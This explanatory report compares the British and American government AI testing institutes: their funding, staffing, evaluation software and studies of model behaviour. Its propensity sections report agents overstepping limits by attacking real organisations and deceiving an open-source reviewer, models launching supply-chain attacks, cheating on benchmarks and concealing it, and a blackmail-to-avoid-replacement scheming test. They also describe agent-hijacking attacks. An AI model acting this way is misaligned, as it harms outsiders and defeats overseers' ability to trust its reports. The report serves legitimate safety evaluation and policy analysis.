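The first two rows are the fairest comparison because they cover the money each centre has for its own work. They still slightly overstate Britain's advantage, since other American agencies pay for some risk testing, such as the nuclear tests of Claude, and CAISI can borrow their experts. The last row understates Britain's advantage, because most of NIST's AI line supports work on reliability and standards. If Congress passes another stopgap funding bill and Britain's extra money arrives, the ratio could rise to about 13.

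UK AISI has more money than CAISI but does not seem to have run more tests. According to DSIT's annual report (DSIT, 2026), UK AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models, while CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. The two counts are not quite comparable, since one model can go through several evaluations, but they suggest that UK AISI's extra money mostly pays for longer tests, research on methods and work outside testing.

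### Staff and computing

DSIT reports that the institute had grown to over 100 technical staff. NIST's whole AI line had 81 posts in 2025. In mid-2026 the institute listed Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, as its interim director. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. By November the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell.

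By a rough estimate, technical and support staff account for less than half of the £66 million budget. If 100 technical staff each cost the $350,000 a year that IFP assumes for an American centre, they would cost about £26 million a year. IFP also assumes one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, a ratio it considers in line with UK AISI's, which would bring the total to at most £31 million. The rest would have to cover policy teams, contractors, computing and grants. The estimate could be too low, because "over 100" technical staff may mean many more than 100, or too high, because British public salaries are usually lower than American ones.

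Computing is the hardest cost to trace. DSIT's annual report lists Isambard-AI, a supercomputer launched at the University of Bristol in July 2025, among the department's wider AI projects rather than under the institute. If researchers at the institute run tests there, the institute's budget understates the cost of its work.

### Which risks does it work on?

The renaming in February 2025 narrowed the institute's mission to security risks. Kyle (2025), the minister responsible, included crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse among these risks, along with weapons and cyber-attacks. Fraud is a serious harm but not a catastrophic one, so even the stated mission covers more than catastrophic risks.

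DSIT's plans show the institute's budget as a single line, so the best guide to how it divides its spending is the work the institute has published or the government has announced. The table sorts seven examples by the harm they address.

| Work | Harm in view | Is the harm catastrophic? |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge Fund grants, 2025 | Misuse, failure of critical systems | Partly |
| Contest to hijack agents, with CAISI, developers and Gray Swan, early 2026 | Theft or sabotage through a user's assistant | Mostly not |
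| Measuring the length of cyber tasks that models can complete | Large cyber-attacks | Yes |
| Test of Kimi K3, with CAISI, July 2026 | Large cyber-attacks | Yes |
| Planning for incidents with AI agents, October 2026 | Agents that escape human control | Yes |
| Letter to the prime minister, November 2026 | AI that improves itself beyond human control | Yes |
| Standards for the G20, planned | Loss of control, misuse, undisclosed incidents | Partly |

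Four of the seven mainly concern catastrophic harm, and two more do so in part. Competition with another country is not the main purpose of any of them, though it was the most common purpose of CAISI's published evaluations. The institute also tests for unsanctioned behaviour and maintains Inspect, its open-source evaluation software.

The count is a crude guide to spending because a letter costs far less than a practice network with 20 machines. It also leaves out unannounced work, and governments tend to announce work on dramatic dangers. Still, only a large amount of unannounced commercial work would reverse the result.

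The government's justifications sound more commercial than the institute's work. In *AI Security Institute* (2025), a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament on the renaming, Kyle presented controlling AI's risks as a condition of the government's growth plans. The Treasury argued in October 2026 that its security package would give investors confidence and help drive adoption. Ministers defending a budget will mention growth whatever the money buys, so the institute's tests are better evidence of its purpose than the speeches.

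### Grants, and money that goes elsewhere

The institute also pays outside researchers. Its Challenge Fund offers £5 million in grants of up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. That is enough for at least 25 projects and equals about 8% of one year's budget. The fund covers research on preventing misuse and protecting critical systems from failure, and the government expects greater public confidence to increase AI adoption. A £200,000 grant could support a small team looking for ways around a model's safeguards, but probably not a randomised laboratory trial as large as Hong and colleagues'.

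Most of the new British money for AI security goes to defence, not measurement. techUK puts the security part of the October package at more than £415 million, of which the institute gets £120 million. Another £165 million is for biosecurity, including £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab. The lab will mainly use AI to detect and track biological threats, rather than measure whether a chatbot could help cause them. The government will also spend £70 million on a centre that uses AI to find weaknesses in infrastructure and £60 million on cyber defence. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) adds £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents with rogue agents.

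This spending helps the government act on test results. For example, a finding that models have become much better at breaking into networks is more useful when another public body has money to repair the networks.

OpenAI and Anthropic will give the biosecurity lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Both companies also submit models to UK AISI for testing. The lab is a separate project, and nothing suggests that the credits have affected any test, but the British government now has a financial reason to stay on good terms with two of the companies whose models it tests.

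### How quickly are cyber skills growing?

The institute's best-known result is about the length of cyber tasks that models can complete without help. Testers usually define a task's length as the time a skilled person needs for it, then compare successive models to calculate how quickly the achievable length doubles. The institute first found a doubling time of eight months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. By February 2026, newer models had reduced it to under five months, and the strongest models released since have improved faster still.

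If the doubling time is d months, the achievable length after t months is:

length = starting length × 2^(t/d)

Suppose a model can complete tasks that take an expert one hour. The table shows how long a task its successors could complete at each rate.

| Doubling time | After one year | After two years | Time to reach a 20-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 hours | 8 hours | 35 months |
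| 5 months | 5.3 hours | 28 hours | 22 months |

The full attack on "The Last Ones", the practice network from the Kimi K3 test, is about a 20-hour task. The two best public American models completed it in most of their attempts, so models could already complete tasks of this length by July 2026, though only in a network without defenders.

A short doubling time is a useful warning to officials about how long they have to prepare. If the length of the tasks models can handle doubles every five months, and a government takes a year to write a policy, models will be able to handle tasks about five times as long by the time it finishes. But the estimate depends heavily on which models and tasks the testers include. There are few very long tasks, so a model that does unusually well on two or three of them can make the trend look steeper than it is.

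Reports of real attacks provide some independent evidence. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Some of that increase could come from victims recognising or reporting such attacks more often, so the increase doesn't confirm the institute's rate.

On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human control. He relied on a letter from the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The directors wrote that AI companies' growing use of AI to build their next models had brought that prospect much closer. They found no reliable evidence that current safety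 techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They also believed that capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee them, but said they were "highly uncertain".

Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Five months earlier, White House officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. This difference in political support may matter as much as the difference in money, because the British public can at least examine and dispute the warning.

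### Why could Britain do this?

Britain set up UK AISI as a new body to evaluate AI, while the United States put its centre, CAISI, inside NIST, a measurement laboratory with many other duties. DSIT funds British metrology separately through the National Measurement System, with £131 million planned for 2026/27. UK AISI therefore has its own line in the budget, whereas CAISI gets only a capped share of NIST's AI money.

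The institute has also been close to prime ministers. In August 2025 Leung became the prime minister's AI adviser while staying on as the institute's chief technology officer, according to 10 Downing Street's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025). In July 2026 Burnham broke up DSIT and moved responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* reports that Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, worried that the reorganisation could take 12 months, which he equated with three generations of frontier models. He asked for assurance that the institute would keep its momentum. The extra £120 million three months later suggests that the institute gained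 from the move, at least financially.

Britain also has less to lose from a harsh report on a leading model, because it would rarely hurt a British-owned company. Companies based in the United States and China develop most of the most advanced models, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Google DeepMind is based in London, but an American company owns it. The US Commerce Department, by contrast, has to promote the companies that CAISI tests.

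Britain has commercial ambitions too, however. The committee hopes the country will become a leading exporter of AI assurance, meaning services that check AI systems for others. That gives the government a reason to want the institute to look competent, which is mostly healthy, and perhaps to want its methods turned into products. The institute's new home, the Cabinet Office, is also responsible for promoting more AI use among civil servants. But the government moved its Sovereign AI Unit, which supports British AI companies, to the business department, which keeps investment at some distance from testing.

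### What the institute cannot do

DSIT says the institute has access agreements with the major frontier developers, but the committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety.

Defenders of voluntary access usually argue that companies are more open with a scientific partner than with an inspector. The number of models the institute has tested gives this some support, as do the weaknesses it found that OpenAI and Anthropic have listed in their own documentation. But the argument is weakest when testing matters most, because a company has more reason to refuse access when a bad result would do more damage to its business.

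The committee proposes keeping the institute as a scientific adviser and creating a separate regulator. The regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause dangerous training, and delay or prohibit a release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The separation would let the institute keep its cooperative relationship with developers. But the two bodies could compete for the same scarce experts, and developers might still become guarded with the institute if its evidence could lead to a ban.

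In October the government said it would explore stronger protections through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, including against AI systems that evade human oversight, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). It then tabled a clause that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026). On 30 November Burnham was still asking companies to be transparent and work with the institute.

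The renaming drew a different objection from the AI Now Institute. Its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) criticises the UK institute's partnership with the Defence Ministry's science laboratory as a move towards using frontier AI in defence and national security. It argues that this use creates its own risks because the models have cyber vulnerabilities. When the UK institute narrowed its mission, people worried about discrimination or free speech lost an advocate inside government, but the topics that matter most to people worried mainly about catastrophe remained. The institute has still warned about loss of control under its new name, and the November letter went well beyond weapons and crime.

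Parliament has had trouble questioning the institute. In a letter to de Zoete, the Business and Trade Committee, as it was then called, complained that it had waited almost two months for a reply to its request for a meeting. The date the institute offered fell in a parliamentary recess. Because the institute depends on trust and has no legal duty to publish, it needs parliamentary scrutiny more than a regulator with a statutory remit would.

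New powers would also be hard to use against companies abroad. Britain could tell an American developer to keep a dangerous model off the British market, and a company with many British customers would probably listen. Stuart Harvey, chief executive of the data company Datactic, told ITPro that transparency should be a condition of operating in Britain. The threat of losing the British market has little force against a Chinese developer that publishes its model for anyone to download, since people in Britain could still run copies.

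## Does public money measure what models tend to do, as well as what they can do?

Most of the government tests described so far measure capability, because they instruct the model to do something, such as break into a practice network. Both governments have also paid for some research on propensity, including whether an agent attacks systems it wasn't told to attack. Most of this research is British, and the best-known result came from an accident.

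### Why propensity is harder to measure

One success is enough to show that a model has a capability. A model that breaks into a network once in ten attempts is capable of it, and testers can improve its prompts and tools until it succeeds. A propensity is how often a model tends to behave in a certain way, so testers who push it towards that behaviour change the rate they are trying to measure.

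A model may behave harmfully too rarely for an ordinary test to show it. After Claude models got into real organisations' systems during cyber tests, Anthropic searched its records for similar cases. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The review found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as severe, according to Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents*.

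The rate also depends on the setting. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra was significantly less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and office work. One simulation recorded 34 flags for serious misconduct by Astra across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket. In a different test by UK AISI, Astra did worse than Sol. Both results could be right, because a model may respect limits in one kind of work and ignore them in another.

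A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, in ways that are hard to predict. It might behave well because it expects to be graded, or attack more freely because it believes its victims are simulated. In April 2026 UK AISI's researchers reported on whether four models would sabotage safety research in a simulated AI laboratory. They used 270 scenarios, with real research code rewritten to look like Anthropic's internal projects, according to AI Tech Connect. They found no confirmed sabotage, though two Claude models often refused the work, and the models could not reliably tell the tests from real use, according to Nexairi Mentis. Newer models may be better at telling the difference. In a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI lists test recognition among the limits of its results and warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish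 reliability across settings.

### The July 2026 incident

In late July 2026, UK AISI was comparing two practice networks. It ran seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs, with live internet access and the developers' cyber classifiers (filters that block hacking) switched off. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems, and staff stopped every run within about an hour.

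AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive the person who reviewed it. The reviewer rejected the code, and the institute has found no evidence of harm.

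| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| **All** | **122** | **10** | **8.2%** |

The agents' job was to attack, but only inside the practice networks. According to OpenAI, the task prompt identified those networks and named several systems the agents should leave alone. UK AISI says it did not specifically tell the agents to avoid deceiving people or to restrict their use of the internet. It had assumed that models with alignment training would not need such instructions.

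### What 122 runs can show

The 122 runs weren't independent. One agent left messages and accounts in public that later agents found and used, so its behaviour could raise the count in other runs. If the runs had been independent, ten bad runs would put the true rate between about 4.5% and 14%, with 95% confidence, but the real uncertainty is larger. The total also depends on how many runs each model got. If UK AISI had given Mythos 5 all 122 runs, the same behaviour would have produced about 25 bad runs instead of ten.

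A clean result would have been less reassuring than it sounds. If each run goes wrong with probability p, the chance that n independent runs all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Even if no agent had misbehaved in the 122 runs, the results would still have been consistent with a misbehavior rate of up to about 2.5% (3/122), or one bad run in 40. By the same rule, the 44 clean runs from the five models that stayed within bounds are consistent with a rate of up to 6.8% (3/44), so they do not show that those models were safer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

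Ruling out rarer behaviour quickly becomes expensive. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 runs without the behaviour, and for one in 10,000 they need about 30,000. On UK AISI's hardest capability test, which it ran without internet access, a successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost a median of $168, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. At that price, 30,000 runs would cost about $5 million, half of what Congress gave CAISI for 2026.

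The 8.2% and 2.5% rates do not describe ordinary use. The public does not get these models with the filters off, and few people ask a chatbot to break into a network. In some of the runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope, and models seem to overstep more when a task is nearly impossible. Most office work does not put them under that pressure. But a customer's agent might work for days with access to email and money, which the July runs did not test. The rate for ordinary use could therefore be far lower or, for some kinds of work, higher.

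### The September simulation

In September UK AISI reported a test of whether OpenAI's models would attempt this kind of attack. It ran the test in a simulation with no internet access and again switched off the cyber classifiers. Each model first received a summary of earlier failed attempts, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*. The testers then counted how often the model completed an attack on simulated outside software that nobody had asked it to touch.

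A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). If each model had the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits both percentages is 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. With 48 runs each, Astra's rate would lie between about 18% and 43% and Sol's between about 2% and 17%, so the difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance, though the difference between Sol and GPT-5.5 could easily be.

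UK AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. The older models never asked. Asking is better than not asking, but it makes the measured rate depend partly on how the testers worded the reply. A firm "no" might have produced a much lower rate, and that difference would matter to a company deploying the model.

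The institute says the main limitation is simulation awareness. It cannot tell whether Astra would have attacked real software, but says this is "possible" based on the transcripts and earlier incidents. The test also checks for an already known kind of failure. UK AISI calls finding new kinds an urgent and open technical question.

### Cheating on tests

CAISI's main published work on behaviour that models weren't asked for began as a check on its own scores. In December 2025 it published the results of a search through old test transcripts for agents that had cheated. NIST defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers built it, in a way that undermines the measurement. CAISI used a language model to search the transcripts, and staff confirmed each case of successful cheating.

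| Benchmark | What the agents did | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 hacking puzzles | Found the answer online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 software faults | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the checks without properly fixing the fault | 0.2% |
| CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, 15 tasks | Crashed the server instead of using the intended weakness | 4.8% |

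These are lower bounds, because the search can miss cases, and they are based on small numbers. CAISI found seven successful cheats in 2,490 transcripts, which came from five models attempting each software task once. On CVE-Bench, several models found the same loopholes in the same few tasks, so the 4.8% reflects faults in those tasks as much as the models' habits. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. All 14 models in the Cybench analysis tried to guess an answer at least once, and none of the guesses worked.

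UK AISI got much higher figures than CAISI in its own cyber tests, but the two sets are not comparable because AISI counted attempts to cheat and CAISI counted only cheats that worked. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, found that every model sometimes broke the rules or went outside the task's scope. Rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. If the other models had a similar number of runs, the gap between the highest and lowest rates is probably real, but GPT-5.4's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol (12.6%) may be due to chance.

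UK AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and thinks how the developer trains it matters more. Testers therefore can't infer from a capability score how often a model will try to cheat, and they can't rely on asking the model either. When asked afterwards, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often had not mentioned it.

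CAISI recommends closing loopholes, setting clear rules and reading transcripts, while UK AISI treats models' attempts to exploit loopholes as a finding in themselves. CAISI's approach is right for a capability test, because a buyer comparing two models needs to know which is better at the work, not which is better at finding loopholes. But if testers close every loophole, they can't see what a model does with one. They could measure both capability and behaviour by running one version of the test with the loopholes closed and another, closely watched, with a harmless loophole left in.

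What a model tends to do can also spoil a commercial measurement. For example, UK AISI says cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Are the tests too artificial?

One objection is that testers who tell a model to hack, remove its filters and connect it to the internet should not be surprised when it hacks. The software developer Simon Willison described the July incident as UK AISI accidentally attacking other companies while it tested models with their safety filters off, which blames the testers more than the models. UK AISI partly agrees, saying that its choices enabled the behaviour to some degree and that it cannot be certain when the agents understood that their targets were real.

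The objection is strong against anyone who quotes 8.2% or 29.2% as the chance that an AI system will go rogue, but weaker against the tests themselves. In some of the July runs the agent had what it needed to solve the task as intended and still went outside it, so the impossible prompts explain only part of the behaviour. The open-source reviewer was also a real person, whatever the agent believed. Similarly, in Anthropic's four incidents, the models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up connected them to real systems.

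Companies and governments also use such set-ups when they work with models before release. Another testing organisation reported similar incidents on 4 August, the day UK AISI published its report, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). An agent that harms outsiders whenever it mistakes them for part of an exercise is dangerous in these set-ups, even if it never does so when the public uses it.

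An artificial setting can also support a fair comparison if every model gets the same one. UK AISI's September figures are good evidence that Astra went out of bounds more often than Sol in that simulation, and OpenAI's office tests are good evidence that Sol did so more often in those tests. Neither is a general measure of trustworthiness, and getting close to one would take many more settings.

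### The October practices

In October, NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for control incidents in training and evaluation, the US government's most direct response to the summer's events. The practices are grouped into five phases: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. According to ExecutiveGov, they include watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down, confirming that the agent is contained before it resumes work, and notifying the government. The agencies adapted them from NIST's existing guidance on handling cyber incidents.

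This is mostly a plan for response. Detection and reporting create records of incidents, but calculating a rate also requires the number of runs. UK AISI's report gives that number for the two models that misbehaved and for the whole evaluation. The count of nineteen unsanctioned actions alone would not show whether the behaviour was common or rare. Counting reports would also make careful developers look worse, since a company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than one that does not.

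Incident records could still fill a gap left by pre-release tests. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic saw Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviour only when it monitored staff use. If developers' incident reports included the model, its instructions, the safeguards in place and the number of comparable runs, the agencies could begin to estimate incident rates across companies.

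### How much of each programme is about propensity?

UK AISI does not publish its spending by topic, but its blog gives a rough idea of its output. Of 41 posts from February to October 2026, eight, or about a fifth, are mainly about what models tend to do. Six of them cover the two studies above, a follow-up on why Mythos 5 acted as it did, cheating, sabotage of safety research, and the conditions under which models act against users' intentions. The other two are about flattery and whether chatbots admit to being AI, which are not catastrophic risks. The share would be higher if work on monitoring agents counted, though that work tests whether people would notice if a model misbehaved.

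Britain also pays for research on how to change what models tend to do. The institute's Alignment Project had funded 60 projects by February 2026, with a total of £27 million from the government and its partners.

The American share is much smaller. By June 2026 CAISI's research blog covered cheating, methods for reading transcripts, contests to hijack agents and measurement science. Only cheating concerns behaviour nobody asked for, and CAISI studied it to keep its test scores valid. None of the seven public evaluations counted earlier had measuring propensity as a main purpose. In January 2026 CAISI asked the public about the security of agents. NIST's spring slides, *AI incident response sketching problem space*, list models that game their goals as one kind of malfunction, but put attacks on AI first among the planned work.

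CAISI may test propensity under its confidential agreements with developers. This would need little new equipment, because cyber tests already produce transcripts in which an agent may have gone out of bounds. Someone would have to check the transcripts for this behavior and record the total number of runs, including those in which the agent stayed within bounds.

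## What evaluation software have governments built, and what is it used for?

Testing a model's capabilities or propensities requires software that gives the model its task, contains what it does, scores the result and records each step. UK AISI wrote Inspect for this purpose and released it in May 2024. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, hoped it would lead to a "shared, accessible approach to evaluations", according to TechRepublic's *U.K.'s AI Safety Institute Launches Open-Source Testing Platform*. NIST's Dioptra is older and began as a testbed for attacks on machine-learning models. CAISI has also released some code.

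### One task in Inspect

An evaluation in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, has a dataset, one or more solvers and a scorer. The worked example in the documentation is based on the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to check whether a child understands that someone else can hold a false belief.

The dataset is a table of questions and correct answers. In one story, Hannah and Noah are on a patio with a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The question is where Hannah will look for it, and the correct answer is the pantry. This doesn't test false belief, because Hannah knows where she put the sweater. A question about Noah would test it, because he left before the move and would look in the bucket. Inspect runs both questions, so the tester has to notice that only one tests false belief.

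The solvers are the steps that produce an answer. In this example, the first adds an instruction to reason step by step, the second sends the question to the model, and the third has the model criticise and improve its answer. For longer tasks, a solver can give the model tools, such as a web browser, and let it work as an agent.

The scorer marks each answer right or wrong. Because the answers may be long, Inspect has a language model compare each one with the correct answer. Searching for the word "pantry" would take less computation, but it would also accept a response that mentions the pantry and then gives the bucket as its final answer.

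Finally, Inspect writes a log with the overall score and a record of each question. To test another company's model on the same questions, the tester only changes the model's name in the command.

Testing an agent that runs its own code requires safety precautions. Inspect can run that code in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the tester's own machine. Testers can also set rules for approving an agent's actions and have a person attempt the same task for comparison. How isolated the sandbox is depends on how testers configure it. UK AISI was running its agents with live internet access when they acted against real organisations in July 2026.

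Inspect has an MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice.

### From school mathematics to hacking

Inspect also has a library of ready-made evaluations, which UK AISI set up with Arcadia Impact, a non-profit, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Allaire, who created Inspect, offered "dozens" of evaluations for safety research. By June 2026 the catalogue, the UK AI Security Institute's *Evals*, had 222 entries, 129 from the institute's own repository and 93 from a package by Meridian Labs, which Allaire founded. The table counts each entry once, under its catalogue heading, although some tests appear in two versions.

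| Subject | Entries | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 72 | 32% | Fixing real faults in open-source software |
| Reasoning | 30 | 14% | Working out what a pronoun refers to |
| Safeguards | 21 | 9% | Whether an agent helps with fraud |
| Science | 20 | 9% | Reproducing the results of published papers |
| Knowledge | 17 | 8% | Questions that many people get wrong |
| Assistants | 14 | 6% | Airline customer service |
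| Cybersecurity | 14 | 6% | Challenges from hacking competitions |
| Professional work and law | 12 | 5% | Aviation regulations |
| Mathematics | 9 | 4% | A high-school competition |
| Images with text | 7 | 3% | Questions about X-rays and scans |
| Scheming | 6 | 3% | Whether a model resorts to blackmail to avoid replacement |

Most of the library is general benchmarks that any developer or buyer might use. Cybersecurity, safeguards and scheming (deceiving or working around the people in charge) make up 41 entries, or 18%. Not all of these concern catastrophe, because the safeguards section includes tests of stereotypes and of concern for animals. Only 15 to 20 entries mainly test hacking skill, knowledge relevant to weapons, or scheming.

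The three headings cover 39 of the 129 entries from UK AISI's repository (30%), but only two of the 93 from Meridian Labs. The catalogue also leaves out some of UK AISI's most serious tests, such as The Last Ones, the practice network from the Kimi K3 evaluation, so it is a poor guide to what UK AISI itself runs.

The software makes little distinction between a harmless test and a dangerous one, as three entries illustrate.

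| | GSM8K | WMDP, biology part | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | School mathematics | Hazardous biological knowledge | Hacking |
| Dataset | 1,319 problems | 1,273 multiple-choice questions | 39 challenges |
| What the model gets | The question | The question | A task, with tools in a sandbox |
| What the scorer checks | The final number | The chosen option | The hidden text that proves success |

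Testers switch from the first test to the second by typing "wmdp_bio" instead of "gsm8k". Whether Britain paid for a commercial tool or a safety tool depends on how testers use it, not on the code.

### Who uses Inspect?

The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* describes how two organizations use Inspect. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, dropped its own framework after trying Inspect for three months. It said Inspect had features, including secure sandboxes for agents, that would have taken Apollo months to build. METR has built its own evaluation platform on top of Inspect, and Mischa Spiegelmock, a member of its technical staff, calls Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect's code.

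UK AISI chose these testimonials, so they don't show how many organisations tried Inspect and gave up. They are still fairly strong evidence, because replacing a working system takes time and money.

The post also says that companies and other governments use Inspect, but it doesn't name any AI developers. The library includes tests designed by Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but outsiders can adapt published tests, so their inclusion doesn't show that either company runs its own tests in Inspect.

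The evidence for CAISI is better, because it has published code that runs on Inspect. According to NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, CAISI's staff spent several days improving AgentDojo, a test of agent hijacking from ETH Zurich. They fixed faults in its scenarios, connected it to Inspect and added more serious attacks. In these, the hijacked agent downloads and runs a stranger's program, sends all of the user's cloud files to an unknown recipient, or emails a phishing link to everyone the user is due to meet.

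CAISI released the result as AgentDojo-Inspect, and the British library now includes the American additions, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *AgentDojo*. This is a small but clear example of the two governments sharing test methods, but CAISI does not seem to have maintained the code. In August 2025 a federal data catalogue, NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, still listed the last change as February. CAISI has since built more advanced hijacking tests, but NIST's slides from March 2026 mention releasing only the earlier code.

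### Dioptra

*Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* (Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues, 2021) describes a testbed in which researchers can easily swap datasets, models, attacks and defences. NIST first showed it publicly in July 2022, according to Nextgov's *NIST promotes testbed to address threats targeting ML systems* (2022). SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing* reports that NIST first built it to test attacks on image classifiers, models that decide what a picture shows.

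Dioptra's early work covered three kinds of attack. In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that the model misclassifies it, for example by putting stickers on a road sign. In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with the training data. In an oracle attack, someone queries the model repeatedly to learn how it works or about its training data.

A defence may stop one attack and fail against another, and the results can change with the model and the data. Five attacks, four defences, three models and three datasets make 180 combinations to test. NIST's *Why Dioptra* calls this a "combinatorial explosion" and presents the software as a way to explore the combinations reproducibly.

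According to NIST's *Workflow Architecture*, Dioptra users start with ordinary Python functions, called tasks, and arrange them into workflows, called entrypoints. For an attack on an image classifier, one task might prepare the images, another train the model and a third alter the images. One entrypoint could then train the classifier and save it, another could create and save the altered images, and a third could measure how often the classifier misreads them.

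To run a workflow, the researcher fills in its settings, such as how much the attack may change each pixel, and submits it as a job. The job waits in a queue until a worker, a container with the necessary software installed, picks it up. The worker records the measurements and saves any files the job produces. Dioptra also keeps snapshots of the resources the job used, so a colleague can repeat the experiment exactly or change one setting and compare the results.

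Dioptra was in pre-release until 26 July 2024, when NIST released the software to meet a requirement in President Biden's executive order on AI.

### Two tools compared

The public figures come from different months, so the comparison is approximate. On the code-sharing site GitHub, stars are users' bookmarks of a project, forks are copies users make to modify, and commits are recorded changes to the code.

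| | Inspect | Dioptra |
|---|---|---|
| Original purpose | Testing language models and agents | Testing attacks on machine-learning models |
| Latest release found | 0.3.271, 26 September 2026 | 1.1.0, 19 February 2026 |
| Commits | 6,128 (June 2026) | 1,019 (February 2026 or later) |
| Stars | 1,281 (August 2025) | 241 (March 2025) |
| Forks | 286 (August 2025) | 40 (March 2025) |

Inspect had about five times as many stars and six times as many commits as Dioptra, although Dioptra had been public for longer. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) lists 93 releases between 3 January and 26 September 2026, or about one every three days. The institute still labels the software a beta, and because it changes so often, anyone repeating an old evaluation should use the old version. Dioptra changes more slowly. PyPI, the main index of Python software, lists 12 authors for it,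 all from NIST or MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government.

There is little evidence that anyone outside NIST uses Dioptra. *Dioptra*, the project's main page, lists intended uses, such as testing a model during development, before a purchase or in an audit, but names no users. NIST's March 2026 slides on its AI work do not mention the software. Adoption may be low partly because interest moved from image classifiers to language models soon after NIST first showed Dioptra.

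Dioptra can run any Python code, so a tester could use it to test a model's knowledge of weapons. But NIST built it to protect models from attackers, and two of its envisaged uses, purchasing and compliance, are close to conformity assessment. It therefore has the more commercial purpose of the two tools, though its tests could also help protect a hospital from a poisoned diagnostic model.

### What testers still have to supply

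An Inspect score is limited evidence of a model's safety, although TechRepublic described it at Inspect's launch as revealing how safe a model is. A score on WMDP, for example, is only a proxy for hazardous knowledge, and testers need a threat model to interpret it.

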